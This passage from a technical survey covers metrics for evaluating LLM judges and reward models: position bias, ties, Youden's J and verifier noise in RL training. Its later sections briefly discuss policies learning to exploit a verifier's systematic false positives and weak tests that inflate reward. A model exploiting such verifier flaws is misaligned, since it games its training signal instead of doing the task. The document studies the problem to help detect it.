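where a is the accuracy and h is half the difference between the two recalls, here 0.2. Because h is squared, even a large bias barely lowers macro F1. The formula also gives no hint of which position the judge favours. The two recalls, 0.90 and 0.50, show both the size and the direction of the bias, so they are the figures to publish.

A gap between the recalls is good evidence of position bias only if the order of the answers is random. If the answers of one language model always come first, the gap may instead arise because the judge is better at identifying that model's wins.

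A more direct test is to show the judge every pair in both orders. If the judge in the example had the same recalls on pairs shown both ways, it would be right in both orders on only 40% to 50% of them. On another 40% to 60%, it would pick the same position twice and so contradict itself.

Mikhailov and colleagues ran this test on twelve judges, which could also answer "tie". Four of them illustrate the range of results:

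| Judge | Picked the first position both times | Picked the second position both times | Gave the same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B has a severe bias towards the first position. Qwen3-32B favours neither position on average, but that doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. Its verdict changed on almost a third of the pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. It chose the same position in both orders on about 11% of pairs, so on another 21% it must have given a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

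Swapping the order of two answers changes judges' verdicts more often when the answers are nearly alike. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to compare versions of the same answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. After a swap, the judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the most stable judge on 24.4%.

### Data stored with the chosen answer first

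Many preference datasets have one column for the chosen answer and another for the rejected one. If an evaluator passes these columns straight to a classification routine as "first" and "second", the human label is always "first".

Suppose the first answer is better in all 100 pairs, and a reward model ranks 80 of them correctly. For the class "first better", the model has 80 true positives and 20 false negatives. False positives are impossible, so precision is 80/80 = 1, and F1 is 160/180 = 0.89. The class "second better" has no true positives and 20 false positives, so its F1 is 0, and macro F1 is 0.44. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, which equals the accuracy, so κ is 0.

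| Measure | Chosen answer always first | Balanced random order |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision, "first better" | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1, "first better" | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| κ | 0 | 0.60 |

Only accuracy remains meaningful when the stored order makes every pair a positive example. Even a model that guesses at random then gets a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. κ is 0 for every model except a perfect one, for which it is undefined (0/0). A paper that reports a precision of exactly 1 and a κ of exactly 0 for a reasonably accurate model has probably made this mistake.

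The remedy is to randomise which answer comes first and change the label to match. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined three datasets of human preferences and randomly assigned the two answers in each pair to positions A and B. Among 1,000 shuffled pairs, the first answer will usually be better in 47% to 53% of them, which is close enough to half that κ approximately equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

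Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't change the accuracy of a reward model that scores each answer separately, only the recorded position of the chosen answer, but it can change the accuracy of an LLM judge. The biased judge in the earlier example would score 90% if the chosen answer always came first and 50% if it always came second, although its real accuracy on shuffled pairs is 70%.

### Ties as a third label

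Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs and call 400 of them ties.

| | Model: first better | Model: tie | Model: second better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: first better** | 180 | 80 | 40 | 300 |
| **Human: tie** | 100 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| **Human: second better** | 40 | 80 | 180 | 300 |
| **Total** | 320 | 360 | 320 | 1,000 |

The model matches the human label on 560 pairs. Deutsch and colleagues recommend this three-way accuracy for testing automatic translation scores because it counts correctly predicted ties as well as correct rankings. Chance agreement is now 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.336, so κ is 0.34. The shortcut for balanced pairs would give 0.12, which is far too low because a random guess among three labels is right less often than one between two.

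Deutsch and colleagues also calculate precision and recall separately for ties and for correct rankings. The model predicts 360 ties, and 200 of them match the 400 human ties, so its precision on ties is 0.56 and its recall is 0.50. It picks a winner in the other 640 pairs and is correct in 360 of them, for a precision of 0.56. Humans picked a winner in 600 pairs, so its recall on rankings is 0.60. The ranking figures don't depend on which answer is listed first, because they combine wins for the first answer with wins for the second.

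### A benchmark with ties on five criteria

The benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues shows how much the share of ties affects a judge's score. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in seven languages. Annotators compared each pair on five criteria, each time choosing the first answer, the second or a tie and explaining why in writing, which produced 11,025 labels.

Twelve LLM judges then compared the same pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues counted an unreadable verdict as an error and weighted every language equally in the average scores. They also scored a baseline that ignores the answers and gives the most common human label for each language and criterion.

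| Criterion | Human ties | Macro F1 of the baseline | Macro F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% | 39.4 | 46.1 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 29.4 | 53.2 |
| Relevance | 42.7% | 23.0 | 58.5 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 26.8 | 40.2 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 22.9 | 49.1 |

Across all criteria, the baseline has an accuracy of 66.0% and a macro F1 of 28.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, has an accuracy of 68.8% and a macro F1 of 49.4, so it leads the baseline by 2.8 points on accuracy and 21.1 on macro F1. It is the only one of the twelve judges with a higher accuracy than the baseline, while nine have a higher macro F1. GPT-5 is second among the judges on both measures, with 65.6% and 46.8.

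The judges lose accuracy mainly because they call far fewer ties than people do. Three of them, GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, were right on only 6% of the safety comparisons in Yoruba. Annotators had called 92.5% of those pairs ties, but the models almost always picked a winner. Combining judges doesn't fix this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons, and in 57% of those cases they preferred one answer where the annotators saw a tie. A majority vote of the five had a macro F1 of 48.9, slightly below Gemini's.

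Neither measure is enough alone. Accuracy places most of the judges below the baseline, although they distinguish the three labels much better than it does. Macro F1 reflects this ability but doesn't show how many unnecessary preferences a judge would produce when labeling data. On the safety criterion, macro F1 also depends heavily on the roughly 5% of pairs (about 120) for which annotators chose a winner.

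Macro F1 has another weakness when a label is very rare. A constant verdict gets an F1 of zero on the other two classes, so its macro F1 over three classes can't exceed 33.3. Yet the baseline scored 48.8 on naturalness in French, where 95.1% of the labels were ties. This score fits an average over only two classes, apparently because all the remaining pairs had the same winner, first or second, and the average left out the unused label. With all three classes included, the baseline would have scored 32.5, just below the best judge's 32.9. An evaluator should therefore fix the list of classes in advance and state how a class with no examples is scored.

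The comparison with the baseline is a little unfair to the judges, because the baseline uses the label frequencies of the test set, which the judges do not know. Only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked the work, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. All twelve judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may recognise ties better.

### Giving a numerical score a tie band

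To predict ties, a reward model that outputs a number needs a tie band: score differences up to a chosen width count as ties.

Deutsch and colleagues propose a procedure called tie calibration for choosing the width. It tries each difference between two scores in the data as the width and keeps the one that gives the highest three-way accuracy. The six pairs below illustrate the procedure.

| Pair | First score minus second score | Human label |
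|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Tie |
| 2 | −0.2 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.3 | Second better |
| 4 | −0.5 | Second better |
| 5 | 0.6 | First better |
| 6 | 1.4 | First better |

With a width of zero, the model is right on pairs 4, 5 and 6. A width of 0.1 adds pair 1, and a width of 0.2 adds pair 2, for five correct out of six. Pair 3 is wrong at any width. At 0.5, accuracy falls because the band now includes pair 4, which the model had ranked correctly. The best width is therefore 0.2, though 0.3 does equally well.

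Calibration lets evaluators compare a numerical reward model with an LLM judge that gives many answers the same grade. On English–German translations, human ratings were equal for 53% of pairs. The scoring model Metric-X gave equal scores to 0.7% of pairs, while GPT-4, prompted to grade translations, gave them to 69.6%. After calibration, Metric-X ranked first with 60.5% and GPT-4 ranked sixth with 57.3%.

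These scores also need to be compared with the baseline of always predicting a tie, which gave 53.4%, only seven points below the top score. A calibrated model can hardly do worse than that, because with a wide enough tie band it predicts a tie for every pair. One system whose scores tended to be negatively correlated with the human ratings still got 53.4% this way.

The best width for one dataset may not suit another. For the scoring model BLEURT-20, the widths that worked best on English–German data from 2021 and 2022 differed by only 0.03, and using one year's width on the other year's data changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. On Chinese–English data, the widths did not transfer. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this was because 23% of the pairs were ties in one year and 41% in the other.

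One defense of calibrating the tie band on the test set is that every model gets the same advantage. This is reasonable for ranking models, but the resulting accuracy overestimates how well a model will do on new data. A developer who plans to use the band should choose it on separate data with a similar share of ties.

Some evaluators choose the width by another criterion. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, scored answers by how many relevant facts they contained and compared the results with users' votes. They tried widths from 0.05 to 0.15 and chose 0.07 because it split the pairs that users had called ties most evenly among "first better", "tie" and "second better". By design, the band therefore finds only about a third of the human ties. The fact scores agreed with users in 54.7% of cases where users preferred the first answer and 52.5%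 where they preferred the second.

Overall agreement sometimes barely responds to the width. Fan and colleagues, whose benchmark has AI agents rebuild scientific figures as slides, compared a judge's scores out of 100 with 4,270 human comparisons. They tried three widths:

| Width of the tie band | Three-way agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 51.2% | 0.25 |
| 2 points | 52.6% | 0.28 |
| 5 points | 50.9% | 0.26 |

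The totals are stable, but the judge's behaviour changed considerably. Annotators picked a winner in 2,990 comparisons and called 1,280 ties. At a width of zero, the judge agreed with 72.4% of the human winners, or about 2,165. It matched about 2,186 labels in all, so only some 20 of its matches were ties. At a width of five points, the published figures imply that it matched at least 500 ties but lost about as many correct preferences. Recall on ties rose from under 2% to around 40% or more, while κ moved by 0.01.

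Fan and colleagues prefer the two-point band because small differences between the judge's scores carry little information. When the scores differed by less than two points, the judge agreed with the human preference only 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. Agreement was 58.2% for differences of two to five points, 70.2% for five to ten, and 87.0% above ten. Agreement rates broken down this way are a useful guide to the width of a band even if nobody has recorded ties.

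A tie band works for separate pairs but doesn't produce a consistent ranking. Deutsch and colleagues give the example of three scores, 1, 2 and 3, with a band width of 1. The first two are tied and so are the last two, but 3 still ranks above 1.

### Ties in the probability model

A tie can also have a probability of its own. Ai and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which Roger Davidson published in 1970, to estimate where in an answer people preferred to see an advertisement. If two options have strengths v and w, the model gives

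P(tie) = ν√(vw) / (v + w + ν√(vw))

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Ai and colleagues also included a term for the advantage of appearing first, so that position bias would not distort the strengths.

The same formula can turn a reward model's scores into three probabilities if each answer's strength is e raised to the power of its score. With ν = 2, equal scores give a 50% chance of a tie and 25% for each answer. If the first answer scores one point higher, the chances are 39% for the first answer, 47% for a tie and 14% for the second. A tie is the most likely verdict whenever the scores differ by less than 2 × ln ν, which is about 1.4 for ν = 2. This range is the tie band in Davidson's model, and fitting ν to human labels sets its width. If ν is 1 or less, a tie is never more likely than both other verdicts.

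### Dropping ties, halving them or counting them as errors

Many evaluators avoid three-way scoring by using a rule that reduces each comparison to a win or a loss. The table below shows the model's scores under five such rules in the 1,000-pair example. It also shows scores for the same model with each of its ties settled by a coin flip, and for a useless model that always predicts a tie.

| Rule | Example model | Its ties broken at random | Always predicts a tie |
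|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair that the people or the model tied | 0.82 | 0.73 | Undefined |
| Drop human ties; a model tie earns half a point | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Drop human ties; a model tie is an error | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Keep all pairs; only an exact match counts | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Keep all pairs; half a point if only one side tied | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Dropping pairs that humans judged as tied removes any penalty for scoring one item in those pairs above the other. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations, four of them equally good. One scoring model gives those four the same score but puts the other two in the wrong order. A second model gives all six different scores. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first model gets 14 right and the second gets 9. Without the six tied pairs, the first model gets eight of nine right and the second gets all nine,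 which reverses their ranking.

Dropping the model's own ties creates a different problem, because difficult pairs can go uncounted when the model scores both responses equally. Something similar happened in the translation data under an older correlation measure, which left a source sentence out of the average if a scoring model rated all its translations equally. A model called MaTESe appeared to beat Metric-X, but its result covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X was ahead.

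Excluding ties can raise κ considerably. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) compared an LLM judge with clinicians on 576 pairs of medical answers. κ was 0.583 with ties included and 0.715 on the 495 pairs that remained after ties were removed. On the Landis–Koch scale, agreement rose from "moderate" to "substantial", although the judge had not changed. Both figures cover only pairs on which all the clinicians agreed, so the judge would probably do worse on an ordinary sample.

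Dropping ties is reasonable when the only question is which of two answers is better. Lee (2026) drops them in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a study of how many votes it takes to tell two language models apart, and describes the result as a best case. Ties are most common when the models are close, so leaving them out makes the difference look larger. If 30 people prefer one model, 20 prefer the other and 50 see a tie, the first model wins 60% of the decisive votes but only 55% if a tie counts as half a win. By Lee's formula, detecting a 60% win rate reliably takes about 263 decisive votes, or about 526 votes in total if half are ties.

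**Counting a tie as half** suits win rates, which estimate how two systems compare on average. Fan and colleagues use it to rank agents, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues use it to compare medical models. As a test of a reward model, the rule gives far too much credit if it also awards half a point when only the model or only the reference label is a tie. In the table, a model that always predicts a tie then scores 0.70, close to the example model's 0.74.

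Scoring ties as half points also discards the reason for each tie. Fan and colleagues asked annotators to mark whether both slides were good or both were bad, and reported the two kinds of tie separately. A developer choosing training data would want to keep the pairs in which both slides are good and discard those in which both are bad.

Some of a judge's ties reflect inconsistency. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed their judge each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed with the order. This removes the direct effect of position bias, but it mixes pairs the judge rates as equal with pairs on which its choices are inconsistent. The biased judge from the earlier example would have ties on 40% to 60% of pairs, even if it never rated two answers as equal.

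**Counting the model's ties as errors** rewards guessing. In the table, the example model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.73 if a coin flip settles its ties, although the coin adds no information. Deutsch and colleagues found the same effect in a correlation measure that translation contests had used for years. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and penalises every tie a scoring model gives. Breaking ties at random raised the score of one such model, MaTESe, from −0.46 to about 0.15. Exact three-way accuracy discourages random tie-breaking because it also removes correct ties, so the example model's score would fall from 0.56 to 0.44.

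## Error rates within each class and Youden's J

A reward model that passes or fails single answers can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the recall of the positive class. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative items that the model wrongly puts in the positive class. William Youden proposed the difference between them in 1950 as an index for rating diagnostic tests:

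J = TPR − FPR

In the 1,000-answer example, J is 0.600 − 0.056 = 0.544. A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that flags the same share of both classes has a J of 0, whether it flags everything, nothing or a random half. If J is negative, the model would do better with all its verdicts reversed.

For two classes, balanced accuracy gives the same information on a different scale:

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

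The two measures therefore always rank models in the same order.

Neither measure changes with the base rate, as long as the answers in each class remain as easy to recognise as before, because TPR and FPR each use answers from only one class. This is why the example model's macro recall stayed at 0.772 at every base rate while its kappa fell. The choice of positive class doesn't affect either measure. With "acceptable" as the positive class, J is 0.944 − 0.400, which is again 0.544.

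The uncertainty of J does depend on the base rate. Its standard error is

standard error = √( TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊ + FPR(1 − FPR)/n₋ )

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative items. For the example model, the 95% interval is about ±0.10 with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, ±0.05 with 500, and roughly ±0.30 with 10. A rare class leaves the expected J unchanged but makes any single estimate of it unreliable.

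### Comparing language models through a judge

Collot and colleagues base their case for balanced accuracy on a common use of LLM judges, which is to find out which of two language models misbehaves more often. If a share x of a model's answers are violations, the judge will flag

measured rate = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

When two models differ by Δx, the FPR cancels and the measured difference is J × Δx. Suppose one model gives unacceptable answers 10% of the time and another 20%. The example judge would report 11.0% and 16.4%, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 5.4 points. Dividing by J recovers the 10 points on average but widens the margin of error, so ±2 points around the measured gap becomes ±3.7 around the corrected one.

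In the safety test, where the base rate of violations was 8.3%, the ranking of the two judges depends on the measure. The more sensitive judge caught 63 of the 83 violations, while the other caught 47 but raised about half as many false alarms.

| | Sensitive judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | **0.90** |
| F1, violations | 0.45 | **0.47** |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | **0.71** |
| Balanced accuracy | **0.81** | 0.75 |
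| Youden's J | **0.61** | 0.49 |

Collot and colleagues call the sensitive judge the correct choice because it preserves 61% of a true difference between models, while the cautious judge preserves only 49%. The evidence that the sensitive judge's true J is higher is that it caught 16 more of the 83 violations. If the two judges' errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in J would run from about −0.02 to 0.27.

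Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Each time, three judges with randomly drawn error rates ranked five language models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then checked how often each measure, calculated on a separate labelled set, would have picked that judge.

| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
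|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The advantage of balanced accuracy over accuracy was largest for rare behaviour. When violations made up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set, the loss from choosing by accuracy was more than twice as large as on a balanced set, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels, the choice of measure mattered more than adding labels.

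These margins may not carry over to real choices, because avoiding a judge that is worse than chance is easier than choosing between two good ones. The simulation drew both TPR and FPR uniformly from 0 to 1, so half of the judges had a negative J and tended to rank the models backwards, and seven in eight scenarios included at least one such judge.

### Sampling noise and uneven errors

J × Δx gives the average measured difference but not its random variation. A judge that raises many false alarms adds noise to every measured rate, and when the behaviour is rare, this noise can outweigh the benefit of a higher J. The next table shows how many answers from each model an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, using the standard formula for two independent proportions.

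| True violation rates | Sensitive judge (J = 0.61) | Cautious judge (J = 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 54,000 | 49,000 |
| 5% and 10% | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 20% and 40% | 230 | 280 |

The two judges are equally useful for comparing models when the base rate of violations is near the original test's 8.3%. Comparing models with the sensitive judge takes fewer answers only when violations are common.

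J is a less reliable guide in another example from Collot and colleagues, where the base rate is 20%. One judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other answers, for a J of 0.225. The second catches only 20% but has no false alarms, for a J of 0.20. The first also has the higher balanced accuracy. But to tell a model with 10% violations from one with 20%, an evaluator would need about 1,700 answers per model with the first judge and 1,100 with the second. J is a good guide to how much of a difference between models shows up in the judge's results, but an evaluator who knows roughly how common the behaviour is can compare judges better by calculating the sample size each requires.

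The argument also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model it compares, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two models both give unacceptable answers 10% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 5.6% of one model's acceptable answers and 8% of the other's. The share of answers it flags will differ by about 2.2 points between the models, even though their true rates are the same. A high J calculated on pooled answers doesn't rule this out, so the labelled set needs enough answers from each model to check the error rates separately.

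### How random errors scale the training signal

J also appears in the theory of reinforcement learning with imperfect pass/fail rewards. Here the positive class is "correct", so the TPR is the share of correct answers that pass and the FPR is the share of wrong answers that pass. The studies below use "verifier" for the program or LLM judge that passes or fails each answer. Most of them train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt from the policy and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

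Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the verifier's reward. If errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct, the expected reward is TPR for a correct answer and FPR for a wrong one. A single formula covers both:

E[r | r*] = FPR + J × r*

Subtracting the group average removes the FPR, which is the same for every answer, and leaves

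E[r − group average] = J × (r* − true group average)

In a group of eight answers, two of them correct, perfect rewards would put a correct answer 0.75 above the group average and a wrong one 0.25 below it. With a verifier that has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the expected differences are 0.525 and −0.175. Both are 0.7 times as large as with perfect rewards, and this factor equals the verifier's J.

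GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This adds a further factor, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the resulting gap between correct and wrong answers is

J / √( q(1 − q) )

where q is the share of answers that pass. Their theory predicts that the sign of J decides the direction of training. If J is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

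They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. A program checked each solution, and the researchers then flipped the program's verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. Each result is an average over five runs of 1,410 training steps, measured on 594 other problems with correct verdicts.

| J | Wrong solutions passed | Correct solutions failed | Problems solved after training |
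|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The untrained model solved about 12.8%. Training changed direction at J = 0, as the theory predicts, and a slightly negative J eliminated nearly all of the model's ability. All the noisy runs ended below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say two passes through the data are too few to tell where the curves would settle, so the experiment does not establish that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

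In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses with a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on simpler Python problems. Their noise rate is the probability of inverting the test results for an entire group of answers. Late in training, the average score was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 0.01 of that at every noise rate up to 20%, where J is 0.6, and was 0.020 lower at 30%, where J is 0.4. The average of each run's best score fell from 0.900 without noise to 0.817 at 40% noise and 0.599 at 50%. The small losses are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, and it covers only variation between training runs on the same 90 test problems.

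Even at 50% noise, where J is zero, training raised the policy's score above its initial 0.487. The noise didn't affect the part of the reward that penalized answers without a properly marked code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

Two verifiers with the same J can also train different policies. At a noise rate of 10%, inverting whole groups gave an average best score of 0.891, while inverting the results of individual answers gave 0.864. Inverting a whole group reverses every comparison within it but leaves other groups untouched, whereas errors on individual answers disrupt the order within many groups. Most of these set-ups had only one or two runs, though the same pattern appeared in a second model.

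Policies also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### False positives and false negatives at equal J

J treats a ten-point rise in the false positive rate and a ten-point fall in the true positive rate as equally harmful. But in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 had different effects. The one whose only errors were false negatives raised the share of solved problems by 3.2 points, and the one whose only errors were false positives raised it by 1.8 points.

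*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar pattern at a much lower noise rate. Training without added noise reached an average score of 48.4 on six benchmarks. Adding 10% false negatives lowered the average to 47.8, and adding 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8, although J is 0.9 in both cases. With a second training method, the average fell by 0.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

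One explanation, based on the formula from Rad and colleagues, limits how far this result applies. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly 12.8% of the time. A verifier that wrongly fails 70% of correct answers passes only 3.8% of all answers, so the few it passes get a higher reward than almost all the others. A verifier that wrongly passes 70% of wrong answers passes 74% of all answers, so a correct answer gets the same reward as most others. In large groups, the gap between correct and wrong answers is 52% of its noise-free size with the false negatives and 23% with the false positives. For groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the figures are 33% and 27%.

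When the policy answers a prompt correctly 87.2% of the time, the figures swap exactly, and false negatives become the more harmful error. The finding that false positives do more harm at equal J may therefore apply mainly to problems the policy usually fails.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations, but they explain that their design cannot show which error is worse. For each group, they decided at random whether to fail all the correct results and whether to pass all the wrong ones. If only one of these happens, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from it. If both happen, every comparison is reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome. The policy scored 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. Each combination was run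 only once, so the difference is probably due to chance.

### Errors that training can amplify

The scaling argument requires random errors. Real verifiers tend to make systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the question or answer, and a policy can learn to produce answers with that feature.

Suppose a verifier passes every correct answer, but also passes the 1% of wrong answers that have a certain feature. Its J is 0.99. Training rewards the feature as much as it rewards correctness. If the feature spreads to 90% of the policy's wrong answers, J falls to 0.10 even though the verifier hasn't changed. A J measured before training describes the answers the policy wrote at that time.

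Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and deliberately flawed verifiers. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematic false negatives, because the policy learned to avoid them. Systematic false positives sometimes stopped progress early and sometimes destroyed the policy's ability to solve the problems, even when the initial false positive rate was very low. In one comparison, a verifier led to worse results than another that accepted all the same wrong answers and more. The outcome depended on how often the rewarded behaviour already occurred and whether it tended to accompany correct work, neither of which is measured by J or the overall error rate.

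Systematic false positives don't always cause such damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks whose original tests accept some wrong programs, and compared them with models trained on a much larger set of tests. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow, which suggests that the model had not learned to exploit the weak tests. The experiments covered 400 training steps with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or models trained for longer might exploit the tests more.

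Wrong reference answers cause another kind of persistent error, because the same correct answer fails every time the question comes up. Averaging over many attempts does not help. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced reference answers to mathematics problems with a model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 8 to 10 points when all were wrong. They also corrected the human errors in a set of database queries, and policies trained on the uncorrected version were 5% to 12% less accurate.

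After comparing such results, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. A fall in J between the two is a warning that the policy has moved towards answers the verifier misjudges.

### When the two errors have different costs

A developer who can put a cost on each error does not need a symmetric measure. If b is the base rate of violations, a judge's expected cost per answer is

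b × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

J ranks judges by the expected harm of their errors only if a miss is (1 − b)/b times as harmful as a false alarm, where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 8.3%, a miss would have to be 11 times as harmful. Accuracy gives both errors equal weight.

In the safety test, the sensitive judge missed 16 fewer violations than the cautious one but raised 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of answers were violations, the sensitive judge would catch about two more violations per 1,000 answers and raise 69 more false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 36 times as harmful as a false alarm for the sensitive judge to be the better choice, yet J would still be 0.61 for the sensitive judge and 0.49 for the cautious one.

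### When a user needs precision

J does not show what share of flags are right, which matters to anyone reviewing the flagged answers. In the safety test, 32% of the sensitive judge's flags are right, so a reviewer reads about three flagged answers for each violation found. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of answers contained violations, the reviewer would read about 20.

Best-of-N sampling also depends on the quality of the answers that pass. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same noisy verifier to train a one-billion-parameter model and to choose among 32 of its answers to school mathematics problems. With 10% of verdicts flipped (J = 0.8), two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from a perfect verifier, but selection kept only 57%. Selection with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%, while selection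 with the noisy verifier raised it to 53.1%.

Training averages over many verdicts, but selection depends on the few answers that pass. If only one of 32 answers to a question is correct, the noisy verifier passes it with probability 0.9 and also passes about three wrong ones, so an answer picked from those that pass is usually wrong.

A judge with a very low J can still be useful if its rejections have high precision. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes language models that checked their own answers to olympiad problems. They rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, so J cannot have been higher than 0.13, but nearly all the answers they rejected were wrong. A developer can therefore train the policy to avoid the rejected answers and treat the rest as unlabelled, since a pass from such a judge is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

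## Human disagreement and the limit it sets on any score

Every measure so far treats the human label as correct, but people often disagree about which answer is better. Suppose a reward model matches 75% of the human labels in a test set. The model is poor if two people would agree on 95% of the same items, but if they would agree on only 70%, it may be more reliable than either of them.

### How often people agree with one another

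Early work on training from human preferences found that annotators agreed with each other a little over 70% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the figure for hired annotators comparing summaries was 72%. The researchers' own agreement varied with the difficulty of the comparison. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy, about 80% when one was a human-written reference, and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data. A separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, although only the first group had passed a screening test.

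*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) popularized the claim that LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the first question of each conversation, two human experts agreed on 63% of votes when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded. GPT-4 and a human agreed on 66% and 85%.

Newer datasets cover more specialised material. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked professional designers to choose between AI-generated graphic designs. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues drew on 3,482 reviews by 200 clinicians for their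 medical comparisons.

| Source | Ties | Human–human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Kept | 63% |
| The same votes | Dropped | 81% |
| Lv and colleagues | Not allowed | 71.4% (Fleiss' kappa 0.43) |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Kept | Krippendorff's alpha 0.47 |
| The same annotators | Dropped | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.68 |
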